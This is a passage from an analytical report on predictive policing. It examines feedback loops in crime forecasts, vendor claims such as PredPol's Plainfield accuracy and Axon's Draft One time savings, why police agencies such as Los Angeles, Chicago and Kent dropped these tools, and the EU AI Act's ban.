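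In the scenarios where a racial gap shrank, officers started with more presence in one group's neighbourhoods and were drifting towards the other's. Semsar and colleagues suspect that the gap would have reopened in the opposite direction if the simulation had run longer. The direction of the drift also depended on the data. With data on all crimes, patrols moved towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios, but when the aftershock model used only aggravated assaults, they moved towards Black ones. We therefore cannot predict from the Oakland result which residents a tool will over-police in another city.

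Some of the assumptions probably exaggerate the loop. Few burglaries happen in front of a police officer, so a 50 percent chance of detection for each officer seems far too high. The simulated patrols also never prevented crime, so the simulation leaves out the distortion in the opposite direction. Semsar and colleagues treated the police records as a complete list of crimes and used one reporting rate for every neighbourhood, which leaves out the unequal reporting that Akpinar and colleagues studied.

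### Evidence from real patrols

The Oakland, Bogotá and Baltimore results, like those from the urn model, come from simulated policing. The field studies measure only parts of the feedback loop. To measure all of it, researchers would need to follow a tool through many rounds of patrol, recording and retraining, and compare it with a version that did not learn from the patrols it directed.

The Southwest hit rates are one such measurement, because they reflect both distortions over a single day. The algorithm's hit rate fell slightly under patrol, and the interval makes a rise of more than about one percentage point unlikely. The rate should have risen if officers had uncovered a lot of extra burglary and theft in the algorithm's boxes. Officers in Pittsburgh made only four arrests around their hot-spot patrols, so those patrols can have added very few arrests to the records. Both trials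 concerned crimes that victims usually report or that are hard to overlook, so they provide little evidence about drug offences.

Isaac compared arrests in the Los Angeles trial divisions before and after PredPol arrived. In the quarter of Southwest's neighbourhoods with the most past crime, the arrest rate rose by 38 percent for Black residents and 45 percent for Latino residents. A feedback loop could produce this pattern, but arrest rates for both groups also rose by at least 20 percent in each of the other three quarters of neighbourhoods. Isaac did not include divisions without the software for comparison, and the software did not train on arrests.

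Isaac also tested whether officers began to manipulate crime counts once the software depended on those counts. People who invent numbers tend to favour some final digits over others, so Isaac checked the last digits of property-crime counts. The distribution of these digits did not change significantly in any of the three divisions during the trial. This test can miss other kinds of manipulation, such as recording a serious assault as a minor one.

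### Remedies and what they cost

Silent tests are the simplest way to protect a measure of accuracy, but they require police to hold forecasts for weeks or months without acting on them. They work best before a force starts to use a tool, when its output has not yet influenced the records. A later silent test is less reliable because the tool has already trained on data from patrols it directed.

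A force that already uses a tool can withhold its forecasts for some boxes or days, chosen at random, much as the Baden-Württemberg trial withheld some burglary alerts. This can add very little crime. Suppose the police in Southwest had withheld one in ten of the algorithm's boxes at random for a year. At the silent test's rate, about 14 crimes would have occurred in those boxes. If patrols prevent 12 percent of crime, they would have prevented about two of these. But the count could easily have been 7 or 22 by chance, so a single division would learn little from a year of this, and several would have to pool their results.

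Random choices can also send an occasional patrol to quiet places, which the urn correction requires. HunchLab varied its top choices slightly in Philadelphia. If a force records the probability of each choice, it can use those probabilities to weight what officers find. Random choices lose some accuracy because officers sometimes go to a box the software ranked lower.

Mohler and colleagues suggest including patrol times and locations in the forecasting model to account for crime that patrols prevented. This requires good records of where officers went, and the Los Angeles researchers found it impractical to collect detailed logs of what officers did. It also requires a sound estimate of how much crime a patrol prevents. A model that learned this from ordinary patrol logs could wrongly attribute quiet days to patrols, the same error as in the 7.4 percent estimate, so random assignment is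 the safest source for that number.

Police also need to record how each crime came to light. A model should give less weight to crimes that officers discover in heavily patrolled places, but it should add back the crimes that victims would have reported if patrols hadn't prevented them. If a force scaled down every crime record in a patrolled area, it would correct for the extra discoveries but underestimate even further how much crime would occur without patrols.

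Evaluators can exclude crimes that officers discover by training and scoring the tool only on victims' reports. They then lose most information about drug offences and other crimes that victims rarely report, and they still have to correct for reporting rates that differ between districts. A survey of residents can estimate those rates. In the example of two districts with 100 burglaries each, dividing the 40 and 20 reports by reporting rates of 40 and 20 percent gives the correct total of 100 for each district. But surveys are expensive, and even the large one in Bogotá reached only about ten people per street, which is enough to compare large districts but far too few to check a forecast for one city block on one shift.

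A force that cannot afford all of these measures could use simulation to choose among them. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) proposes simulating a system many times under different assumptions to find which most affect its fairness over time. For a burglary forecast, the force might vary the share of crimes that officers discover, the effect of patrols and the gap in reporting between districts. If the gap in reporting mattered most, a survey would be a better use of money than satellite tracking in patrol cars.

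## How well did vendors' claims survive checking?

Most claims looked weaker once somebody checked them, although some of the checks had weaknesses too. PredPol's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, rarely matched a later crime, but they were better than the published success rate suggests. An AI tool said to cut officers' report-writing time by 82 percent had no detectable effect on that time in a randomised trial. The most common claim, that crime fell after a police force bought the software, is the hardest to interpret.

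### Atlanta's before-and-after figures

In July 2013 the Atlanta police began a 90-day pilot of PredPol in two of the city's six zones, aimed at burglary, car theft and robbery. Police Chief Magazine's *Predictive Policing in Action in Atlanta, Georgia* reports that total crime in the two zones fell by 8 and 9 percent from the previous 90 days, while it rose by 1 to 8 percent in the other zones. PredPol's own post, *Atlanta crime rate reduced by 19% with Predictive Policing* (2014), gives the falls as 7 and 9 percent. In November 2013 the police extended the software to the whole city. That left no zones without it, so a citywide figure like the headline's 19 percent can be compared only with earlier periods or other cities.

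The pilot at least had the other four zones for comparison, which helps to rule out seasonal changes and citywide trends. But six zones form only 15 possible pairs. If the police had picked the pilot pair by lottery and the software did nothing, those zones would still have had a 1 in 15 chance, or about 7 percent, of showing the two best results. So even that outcome would not meet the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

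### How crime can fall without any effect

If the police chose the pilot zones because crime there was high, the result would be even less convincing. Suppose a city has six zones that each average 100 burglaries a quarter, and the counts vary only by chance. The police give the two zones with the highest counts software that does nothing. The table shows typical counts for the first quarter and the expected counts for the next.

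| Zone | Burglaries before | Expected burglaries after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (pilot) | 113 | 100 | −12% |
| B (pilot) | 106 | 100 | −6% |
| C | 102 | 100 | −2% |
| D | 98 | 100 | +2% |
| E | 94 | 100 | +6% |
| F | 87 | 100 | +15% |

Burglary falls by 9 percent in the pilot zones and rises by 5 percent in the others, much as in Atlanta. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A very high count is usually partly bad luck, which is unlikely to repeat.

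This does not show that the same thing happened in Atlanta, where the police may have chosen the zones for other reasons. The effect is also smaller in busier zones. With 1,000 burglaries per zone, the same choice would produce a fall of about 3 percent, or somewhat more if counts vary more than chance alone would cause.

The timing of a purchase can have the same effect as the choice of place. If a district averages 100 burglaries a month, its worst month of the year will typically have about 116 by chance alone. A chief who buys software after that month can expect burglaries to fall about 14 percent the next month, even if the software does nothing.

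A vendor can also choose which customers to write about. In a press release, PredPol (2013) cited a 6 percent fall in street violence in North Kent and a drop in burglary in Alhambra, California. If a vendor had 38 customers that each averaged 100 targeted crimes per period, and its software had no effect, chance would still give about nine of them a fall of 10 percent or more, and the vendor could accurately report these falls as success stories.

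A force can avoid the first two problems by listing its high-crime zones and randomly choosing which ones get the software. Both groups should then regress toward the mean equally. Results from Los Angeles show how much the choice of comparison matters. According to The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), an early test there was credited with a 9 percent fall in property crime in the division using the algorithm, against a 0.2 percent rise in the rest of the city. In the randomised comparison, crime was about 1 percent lower with the algorithm's map than with the analyst's. Both results can be right, because the 9 percent figure includes any benefit from sending officers to marked boxes at all.

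### Where PredPol's forecasts fell

PredPol also claimed that leaving race out of its data "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations" found with other predictive tools. The Markup and the news site Gizmodo examined 5.9 million forecasts for 38 US police agencies. They had found the forecasts on an unsecured server through a link on the Los Angeles police website.

The Markup compared the most heavily targeted neighbourhoods in each of the 38 jurisdictions with the jurisdiction as a whole. Those neighbourhoods had a larger share of Black or Latino residents in 32 jurisdictions and a larger share of low-income households in 27. But the correlation between a neighbourhood's number of forecasts and its share of Black or Latino residents was typically only about 0.15, and ten jurisdictions did not follow the general trend.

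PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, called the data incomplete and erroneous. He said one department had doubled up some shifts by mistake. He also said at least 20 departments' files included forecasts made after their contracts ended, but the journalists had already removed forecasts outside contract dates. His more substantial reply was that some areas got more boxes because people there reported more crime.

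The journalist Jesse Singal (2022) made a similar argument in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims*, objecting that the investigation never checked whether the forecasts were accurate and made too much of differences in how often victims report crime. In the national figures Singal cites, 54 percent of Black victims of violent crime reported it to the police, compared with 46 percent of white victims. But Black people were also about 2.2 times as likely to be victims of a completed violent crime. At those reporting rates, the ratio in police records would be about 2.6, so most of the recorded gap would reflect a real difference in victimization. These are national figures for violence, and many of PredPol's forecasts were for property crime, but they are a reason not to treat every disparity in the forecasts as an error.

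The company's founders had evidence that an accurate forecast can still burden some residents heavily. In a 2018 study, they estimated that their algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents. They also found a way to reduce the gap, but it made the forecasts somewhat less accurate. MacDonald said the company did not adopt the change, because it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. He also said the company did not send the study to its customers.

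PredPol responded to the Oakland simulation by saying that it did not forecast drug crime. This simpler claim did fail, because the leaked files showed that four agencies had used the software to forecast drug crime between 2018 and 2021. One of them, Piscataway in New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 drug forecasts. MacDonald said the company advises against this but leaves the decision to the police. Piscataway's chief did not recall any such advice.

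### The Plainfield check

Almost no agency would say which boxes its officers had visited, so the 2021 investigation did not test accuracy. Plainfield did provide those records, but they showed so few visits that the journalists first assumed the data were incomplete. Police officials then explained that they had hardly ever used the software to direct patrols. Officers had been in only 129 of 23,760 boxes during the forecast period, apparently by coincidence, which made Plainfield close to an ideal silent test, where predictions are made but not acted on.

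The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) left out those 129 forecasts and compared the other 23,631, from February to December 2018, with crime reports. Fewer than 100, under half a percent, matched a reported crime in type, place and shift.

That number is low mostly because the software marked so many boxes. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) counts only 336 crimes of the predicted types over the whole period, so even a perfect set of forecasts could have been right only about 1.4 percent of the time, or slightly more if boxes overlapped. In Southwest Los Angeles, where the algorithm clearly beat the analyst, only about 1 percent of its boxes had a crime.

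A better measure is the share of crimes that the forecasts caught, which was 34 of 336, or 10 percent. A rough calculation can test The Markup's description of the software as "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map". Plainfield covers about six square miles, enough for roughly 465 boxes of the size used in the check. The last column shows how many crimes the same number of boxes would have caught if placed at random.

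| Crime type | Forecasts | Reported crimes | Crimes caught | Expected from random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,766 | 139 | 20 | About 3 |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 116 | 8 | About 4 |

For robbery and assault, the software did roughly seven times better than random guessing. For burglary, it did about twice as well, but that difference could be due to chance. Neither result is a strong reason to use the software, because a map of last year's crimes would also beat random guessing, and the check did not compare the software with one.

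The number of boxes is still a fair criticism. Plainfield received 80 forecasts a day and had about one crime a day of the predicted types. If officers had spent 20 minutes in every box, they would have used about 27 hours of patrol a day, and a predicted crime occurred in one of the boxes only once every nine days. Even then, they would usually have missed it, because each forecast covered a shift of more than 11 hours. The company had warned another customer, the police in Elgin, Illinois, that the software might not work well in places with little crime.

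Geolitica, formerly PredPol, did not respond to the findings. Captain David Guarino of the Plainfield police said the force had wanted to reduce crime, but "I don't know that it did that". The software cost $20,500 for the first year, and Guarino thought a summer mentoring programme might have been a better use of the money.

The company's website carried praise from a Plainfield sergeant, who described a robbery ten feet from a prediction and said he had trained more than 100 officers to patrol the boxes. Guarino did not know of the robbery. It may well have happened, since 20 robberies and assaults fell inside the boxes. With 80 boxes a day, even poor software will sometimes place one near a crime.

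### Why independent checks are rare

PredPol's founders published the core of their method, so outsiders trying to check it mostly lacked information about how police used the software, not about the algorithm. The journalists filed more than 100 records requests, and most agencies refused to provide any data. The sheriff's office in Calcasieu Parish, Louisiana, would not even confirm that it had the software. MacDonald would not give the number of customers either. He did offer the journalists free use of the software on public crime data if they dropped the leaked forecasts. They declined, though this access could have let them compare the software's forecasts with an ordinary hot-spot map.

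Outsiders could learn less about other tools. Chicago declined to disclose the variables behind its list of people at risk, according to the R Street Institute, a US think tank. Basic facts about the Los Angeles programmes came out only after years of litigation over public records. When outsiders cannot get the data, most of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the result, such as the PredPol founders who ran the Los Angeles trial.

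Evidence can also disappear when a company is sold, as HunchLab's log files from the Philadelphia trial did. ShotSpotter bought HunchLab in 2018 and renamed the product ShotSpotter Missions, according to Ratcliffe and colleagues. ShotSpotter later became SoundThinking, which hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers when Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. When asked about Plainfield, SoundThinking said it had not bought the source code for the crime predictions. Its customers therefore cannot assume that the old results, good or bad, apply to the product they now use.

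Even when someone checks a vendor's claims, the contract can make the result less useful. Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras, now sells AI features together with its cameras and Tasers. In Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?*, a police official in Kennewick, Washington, said a new contract would have cost about the same with or without the AI. When leaving out the AI saves little money, a police department has little reason to ask whether it works before signing.

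### Did AI cut the time officers spend on reports?

Axon's Draft One transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and uses a language model to draft the report, which the officer corrects and signs. Axon advertised it with a statement from police in Fort Collins, Colorado, that Draft One had cut report-writing time by 82 percent.

*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial of whether Axon's Draft One helps police officers write reports faster. Working with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire, the researchers assigned 42 officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. They registered their analysis in advance, and Axon did not fund the study. Across 755 reports, they found no significant difference between the groups in the time from opening a report to submitting it.

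The main estimate is almost useless on its own because it is so imprecise. It is a saving of 30 minutes per report, with a 95 percent interval from a saving of 107 minutes to a loss of 48. The researchers had planned to detect a saving of 10 minutes, based on past reports, whose times had a standard deviation of 47 minutes. In the trial, the standard deviation was more than 500 minutes because some reports stayed open for a very long time. The smallest effect the trial could reliably detect was therefore about 111 minutes, which was the average time for a report in the control group.

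A second analysis used the logarithm of the time so that a few very long reports could not dominate the result. The estimated saving was 2 percent, with an interval from a 20 percent saving to a 20 percent increase in time. This rules out a saving close to 82 percent in Manchester. It does not justify the paper's conclusion that police can expect no time savings, since a saving of 10 or 15 percent would also fit the data.

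Adams and colleagues suggest that officers already used templates for common incidents and that much of the work is entering details of people and property, which the tool did not do. The trial tested a 2024 version built on GPT-4. Newer models may write better drafts, but that would not remove the data entry.

Axon replied that Draft One had saved 2.2 million minutes over 100,000 reports, or 22 minutes each. That figure probably comes from officers' own estimates. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper by staff of Axon and a university, reports that users of Axon's drafting system claimed to save 21.93 minutes per report, or 42 percent. That percentage is half the advertised saving, but still well outside the range consistent with the Manchester data.

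Officers' estimates are a poor guide to whether the writing tool saves time. *Writing at the speed of hype* (Boehme, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey conducted after the trial, in which 48 percent of the officers who had used the tool said it saved them time. Officers who had not used it rated its effect on speed about as highly. Barter, a Manchester police lieutenant and co-author of the trial, thinks that writing with the tool feels faster because it takes less mental effort.

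Evidence from elsewhere is more limited but suggests the same. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, also concluded that Draft One did not save time, according to the EFF, a digital rights group. In Hertfordshire, England, a different tool added 18.5 minutes per incident, according to Adams in a post from the ACLU, a civil liberties group that opposes AI-written police reports.

### Were the AI-written reports better?

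Axon also claims that its system improves reports. Kulkarni and colleagues had 24 experts rate 113 pairs of reports without knowing which the system had helped write. The assisted reports scored higher on terminology (4.20 against 3.97 out of 5) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75), and about the same on completeness, neutrality and objectivity.

The results of a 2026 test by Adams and colleagues were less favourable. They asked 92 police supervisors to rate 80 reports from the Manchester trial, again without telling them which were AI-assisted. The supervisors saw no overall difference in quality but rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy (p = 0.038). They could not tell which reports had used AI, and approved about 22 percent of each kind.

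Neither test is strong enough to settle the question. Both measured about six outcomes, and none of the significant differences would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Only 20 of the 80 reports in the second test were written using AI. The supervisors also judged how accurate a report seemed rather than checking it against the video.

Blind ratings are better evidence than opinions from people who know about the tool. Manchester's supervisors told Boehme and colleagues that reports had become noticeably better and more complete, but blind reviewers of reports from the same trial found no such improvement.

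### Evolv's weapon scanners

In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv, which sells AI security scanners to schools and other venues, of making false claims about how well the scanners detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. The FTC proposed a settlement that would ban the company from making such claims without evidence and let some schools cancel their contracts, which generally ran for several years.

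The two halves of Evolv's claim have to be tested together, because a scanner that sounds an alarm for everybody will catch every weapon. Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims* reports that Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting in 2023 to catch more knives. The company acknowledged that the scanners could still miss some, and that the setting would probably cause more false alarms and might require extra staff. It also recommended conveyor belts for screening harmless items separately. According to the complaint, these steps made the system resemble an ordinary metal detector, which costs less.

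Because Evolv settled, no court weighed the evidence, and the complaint's claims remain allegations. The proposed order would still require Evolv to have evidence for a claim before making it, and police forces could ask the same of any vendor before signing a contract.

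## Why did police agencies stop using these tools?

Most agencies that stopped using forecasting tools could not show that the tools reduced crime, and eventually no longer wanted to pay for them or defend them in public. Trial results had little influence on these decisions. Los Angeles and Pittsburgh stopped despite favourable published results from experiments, and Chicago kept its list of people at risk for three years after an evaluation found no evidence that it protected anyone.

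| Agency and tool | Stopped | Reason given | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baden-Württemberg, PRECOBS | End of 2016 | Licence expired, partly because the benefit was uncertain | A second test in 2017–18 |
| Kent, PredPol | March 2018 | Cost, effectiveness and a new policing model | No named replacement |
| Mountain View, California, PredPol | June 2018 | "Mixed" results | Not known |
| Palo Alto, California, PredPol | By 2019 | No value found | Not known |
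| Los Angeles, Operation LASER | April 2019 | Inconsistent data | A new scheme that still used hot spots |
| Chicago, risk scores | November 2019 | None published by the inspector | Home visits continued without the scores |
| Los Angeles, PredPol | April 2020 | Budget | Crime density maps |
| Pittsburgh, hot-spot forecasts | By June 2020 | Concern about racial bias | Not known |
| Santa Cruz, California, PredPol | Banned June 2020 | Concern about racial bias | Not known |

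### Los Angeles

Besides PredPol, Los Angeles had a programme called Operation LASER, which began in 2011 and had spread to 16 of the city's 21 police areas by 2018. One part sent officers to zones with a lot of gun violence, which analysts picked without forecasting software. The other part was a list of "chronic offenders" in each area. Analysts gave people five points for gang membership, five for being on parole or probation, five for each recent violent-crime arrest or gun incident, and one for each "quality police contact". The 12 people with the most points went on the list.

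In August 2018 the city's Police Commission, a civilian board, asked its inspector general to review both programmes. The inspector general's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) found that areas chose people for the list in different ways. Most people on the list had few or no contacts with the police, and officers often reported that they could not find them. About half had no gun-related arrest in the database. No written rule defined a "quality police contact", though staff said it meant one linked to a gun. If officers applied the term loosely, they could raise people's scores just by stopping them.

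The records for the LASER zones were also poor. Three zones contained police stations, and police cars parked at them may have accounted for up to a third of all recorded patrol time. Violent crime fell by 5 percent inside the zones from 2017 to 2018 and by 4 percent outside them. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven of 13 areas, about as many as we would expect by chance. The police had chosen the first areas for LASER's 2015 expansion because they had a lot of violent crime the year before, so some of any later fall there could be regression to the mean.

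The inspector general found that two sets of patrol records for PredPol did not match. In the Devonshire area, the department's system recorded 3,877 hours in the boxes in 2018, while PredPol's recorded 901. In Harbor, the department's system recorded 9 hours and PredPol's recorded 373. The department's system relied on officers to log in and out, while PredPol's used vehicle tracking.

Officers spent much less time in the boxes than they had in the randomised trial. The average was 617 minutes per division per day in the trial, but about 119 minutes per area per day in PredPol's records for January 2019 and about 221 in the department's records for 2018. About 74 percent of the visits in January 2019 lasted less than a minute, so many were probably just officers driving through. Even if the trial's estimate of a 7.4 percent reduction in crime had been sound, it would not have applied to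 so much less patrol time.

The inspector general cautioned against drawing strong conclusions about either programme's effect on crime. It recommended written rules, better records and independent evaluations, but did not recommend ending either programme.

The police stopped issuing the offender lists in August 2018, but the public did not learn this until March 2019. They ended the rest of LASER in April 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). A spokesman said the data were "inconsistent" and the department recognised the concerns of the public and the commissioners. One commissioner called the decision a recognition that the programmes had eroded public trust. At a hearing that week, the police chief, Michel Moore, had still credited the department's data programmes with the lowest crime rates in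 years.

The department used PredPol for another year. Government Technology reported that in October 2019 Moore announced changes to how the department used it, but rejected the charge that it unfairly targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. A memo dated 15 April 2020 ended its use immediately, citing the city's financial crisis and the pandemic. Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a campaign group, told BuzzFeed News that the real reason was organised opposition.

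Moore cited projected costs of "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020). A year earlier, the inspector general had reported that the department was getting the software free, so the cost may have been new. Money and opposition could both have mattered, because a tool with organised opponents and no proven benefit is easy to drop when a city has to make cuts.

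### Chicago

The Chicago Office of Inspector General published its *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) almost three months after the police had shut the programme down. By then, the 2013 pilot's list of 426 people had become a set of scores for about 400,000. The model scored everyone arrested in the four years before a calculation, even for minor, non-violent offences. It left out people who had been shot but never arrested, although it was supposed to identify likely victims as well as offenders.

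The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. Some records showed criminal activity after the person's date of death. The only training material for commanders described an older version of the model, and two commanders knew of no formal training. One commander thought that about 95 percent of people with a score were gang members or associates, but the police had confirmed only 16 percent as gang members. Senior staff told the inspector that no outside agency could see the scores, but the county sheriff had access and prosecutors sometimes received them.

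The inspector does not give the police department's reason for stopping, but the timing suggests that money mattered. The department had developed the models with $3.8 million in federal grants. The grant period ended on 30 September 2019, and the programme ended on 1 November. As late as January 2019, the police had no plan for running the programme without the grant. They also could not have continued alone, because the Illinois Institute of Technology had built the model and calculated the scores, and the police still did not have a copy of the model in August, when they told the inspector they would close the programme.

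Some accounts give the inspector more credit. *Politicians Move to Limit Predictive Policing After Years of Controversial Failures* (Thomas, 2024), for example, reports that the programme ended after the inspector raised concerns about whether it worked. The inspector may have influenced the decision, since the review was already under way when the police made it. The ACLU of Illinois said the police should never have used the databases, given years of public criticism and "a study showing them ineffective". "Ineffective" overstates the findings of the 2016 evaluation, which were too imprecise to rule out a large benefit.

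### Kent and two small Californian cities

Kent Police stopped using PredPol in March 2018, after five years. The software cost £100,000 a year, and a review of its cost and effectiveness contributed to the decision, according to KentOnline. The force also said it had a new policing model centred on victims and witnesses.

Superintendent John Phillips said the software had a good record of predicting where crime was likely, but that it was "more challenging" to show that the force had used that information to reduce crime (BBC News' *Kent Police stop using crime predicting software*). This matches the published evidence, because the Kent trial was a silent test that measured only accuracy.

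The chairman of the Kent Police Federation, which represents officers, had found the software useful but said officers had less time for it as crime rose and resources shrank. PredPol's chief executive called Kent a "customer on pause". The force later confirmed to The Canary that it had not renewed the contract. Warwickshire and Cheshire police told the outlet that they had also stopped using predictive policing.

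Palo Alto's police used PredPol for three years. "We didn't get any value out of it," a spokeswoman said in a news report reposted as *Police Departments Begin Dumping Faulty Pre-Crime A.I. Programs* (2019). Neighbouring Mountain View dropped the software after a few years because of "mixed" results. Neither statement mentions a comparison group, so the police may have meant only that they noticed no improvement. Small cities have few crimes to predict, as Plainfield's experience showed, and would struggle to detect a modest benefit.

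### Baden-Württemberg

Gerstner and Dohse report that the police in Baden-Württemberg let their PRECOBS licence expire partly because the first evaluation was inconclusive. In October 2017, the state's data protection commissioner went further and announced that the software had hardly any positive effect (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, *Big Data bei der Polizei*, 2017). By then the police were already testing it again.

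Home burglaries in the Karlsruhe police area fell by about half between 2014 and 2017, which weakened the case for the software. The force had less need for burglary forecasts, and the software issued fewer alerts, which made its effect harder to measure.

Gerstner and Dohse interviewed two of the analysts who operated the software and two senior detectives. All four were broadly positive about it, mainly because it gave them a quick overview of recent burglaries, so dislike among users does not seem to have been the problem here. The analysts also thought that patrol officers more readily accepted instructions that came with an alert. Both detectives brought up the cost. But the interviews covered only four people, chosen for their role in the project, and don't show what the patrol officers who had to act on the alerts thought.

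The Swiss canton of Basel-Landschaft stopped using the PRECOBS software in 2020 because it no longer met the canton's needs for crime analysis, according to AlgorithmWatch CH, a group that investigates automated decisions. The group also reports that the three cantons with the software were not among the best at reducing burglary. This is weak evidence against the software, because cantons differ in many other ways and those with a burglary problem may have been the most likely to buy it.

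### Pittsburgh and Santa Cruz

Pittsburgh's experiment had reported less violent crime and no sign of excessive arrests. But in June 2020, Mayor Bill Peduto disclosed that the city had suspended the programme, citing concern about racial bias. The decision does not contradict the trial's results, because the trial measured crime and arrests and could not show whether residents found the patrols acceptable.

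In June 2020, during the nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd, the Santa Cruz city council voted to ban predictive policing, the first US city to do so. The city had been one of PredPol's first customers, but its police had already stopped using the software, so the ban only prevented its return.

The Markup's investigation found that PredPol often recommended daily patrols around public housing. It was published in December 2021, too late to influence any of the decisions in the table, though earlier work such as the Oakland simulation could have influenced them.

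### How much did evidence matter?

Baden-Württemberg's first decision is the only one in the table clearly reported to have been influenced by a formal evaluation, and that evaluation had no control group. A working paper published the results of the later randomised test in July 2023, five years after the test ended, although the police may have had them sooner. The Dutch phase-out in 2025 also followed an internal evaluation, but the evaluation's findings are not in the public register.

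Favourable evidence did not keep a tool in use either. The Los Angeles inspector general's review cited the randomised trial's favourable headline result, and the police dropped the software a year later. CrimeSolutions has a separate entry for predictive policing based on the aftershock model, which it rates "Promising" because of a randomised trial.

"No demonstrable benefit" can mean that a good evaluation found little or no effect, or that nobody had collected the data to find out. Kent and Los Angeles mostly lacked the data, because both had extended the software across their whole territory and left no comparison group. The end of these programmes is therefore better evidence that the police managed and measured them badly than that forecasts cannot reduce crime.

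Agencies also had other, overlapping reasons. Cost came up in Kent, Los Angeles and Baden-Württemberg, but even a cheap tool is hard to justify if nobody can say what it achieves. Poor records made it harder to tell what the tools achieved in Los Angeles and Chicago. Officers in Kent had too little time for the software, and officers in Plainfield rarely used it. Public opposition probably mattered most for LASER and in Pittsburgh and Santa Cruz. PredPol's successor, Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023, too late to explain any of these cases.

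### Did police drop the name and keep the practice?

Campaigners in Los Angeles argue that the police continued these practices under a new name. Architecture of Surveillance's *Neighborhood Engagement Areas (NEAs)* calls the department's 2020 programme a "rebranding and continuation" of hot-spot policing, predictive policing and the place-based part of LASER. The department's own staff describe the programme in a guide, *Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing in the Los Angeles Police Department* (Hackman, Medina and colleagues, 2021).

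The guide supports much of the campaigners' case. Analysts identify "Neighborhood Engagement Areas" with crime and low community engagement in the past year. The police still use "algorithm-generated density maps" for property crime, and they track officers' locations partly to check that they spend enough time in the chosen areas. According to the campaigners, one of these areas was a single supermarket in East Hollywood, with a mobile police station parked outside. LASER had also targeted individual shops and car parks. The guide commits the police to analysing crime trends using only four kinds of data, but its list has a fifth entry for "any other necessary elements", such as information about suspects.

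But the guide puts more weight on working with residents and measuring their trust in the police. The density maps it describes show where crime has clustered, much like an ordinary hot-spot map, and PredPol no longer picks a new set of small boxes for each shift.

Dropping the software and keeping hot-spot patrol is sensible given the trial evidence. But this may change little for residents who objected to heavy policing, because the burden comes from what officers do rather than from the software.

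Chicago police also still visit people they consider at risk and offer them social services, but they no longer use the scores to choose whom to visit. Under the department's rules, someone who has received such a visit may face harsher charges if arrested again. Dropping a flawed score does not help much if officers replace it with untested judgment, and the inspector recommended checking whether any evidence supports the other methods they use to choose people.

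At the National Academies workshop, the law professor Andrew Ferguson said that the term "predictive policing" had fallen out of favour while "data-driven policing" remained popular. Jim Bueermann, a former police chief, said that companies were renaming and repositioning the tools and that some could soon become standard. If the tools are being renamed, a count of agencies that have dropped "predictive policing" will overstate how many have stopped forecasting crime.

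### What police use in 2025 and 2026

Place-based forecasting continues under newer product names. SoundThinking has sold the successor to HunchLab as ResourceRouter, which directs patrols to areas at higher risk.

In August 2025, the UK government announced plans for an interactive crime map of England and Wales by 2030, which would use AI to help predict where crimes such as knife attacks are likely. In *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) doubt that very fine-grained, real-time maps are useful, because each map square has so few crimes. They note that police can already find stable hot spots of violence by combining their own records with hospital and ambulance data.

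The same paper reports a workshop where 15 police staff, 11 community representatives and four academics worked in groups to rate uses of AI in policing. All three groups that rated hot-spot mapping called it a medium risk, acceptable only in specific contexts with rigorous checks. All four groups that rated tools for predicting individual offending called them unacceptable. Most participants came through networks concerned with racial bias in policing, so the ratings do not represent the public or the police as a whole.

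Some British forces have nevertheless built large systems around data on individuals. In *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, Wilding and Burgess describe a database that Bristol's council and the local police launched in 2016. It holds data on nearly half a million people, including police intelligence, housing status and mental health records.

Amin (2026) reported in *Revealed* in September that five police forces in the East Midlands were leaving a pilot with Palantir, a US data company, because the regional unit in charge had decided not to continue. This is only loosely a case of police abandoning forecasts, and it gives little evidence of whether forecasting works. Palantir's platform brings together records from separate databases so that officers can search them in one place. Police can build forecasts or risk lists on top of it,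 as Los Angeles analysts did to compile LASER's offender bulletins, but they can also use it just to look up a suspect's car.

Baden-Württemberg has meanwhile moved towards broader data analysis. The *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses des Inneren, für Digitalisierung und Kommunen*, from a committee of the state parliament (Landtag), recommended passing a law on automated police data analysis.

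### What the law forbids

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited selling or using an AI system to assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime, based solely on profiling the person or on their personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

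The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably. A tool that also uses other kinds of evidence may fall outside it, though the Act still treats many such tools as high-risk. Jorgensen and colleagues write that the requirements for high-risk uses include impact assessments, transparency and human oversight, and that critics find the exceptions for law enforcement too broad. The ban also applies only to predicting the risk of offending, so it would not cover a model that predicts only who will become a victim, as the first version of Chicago's list did.

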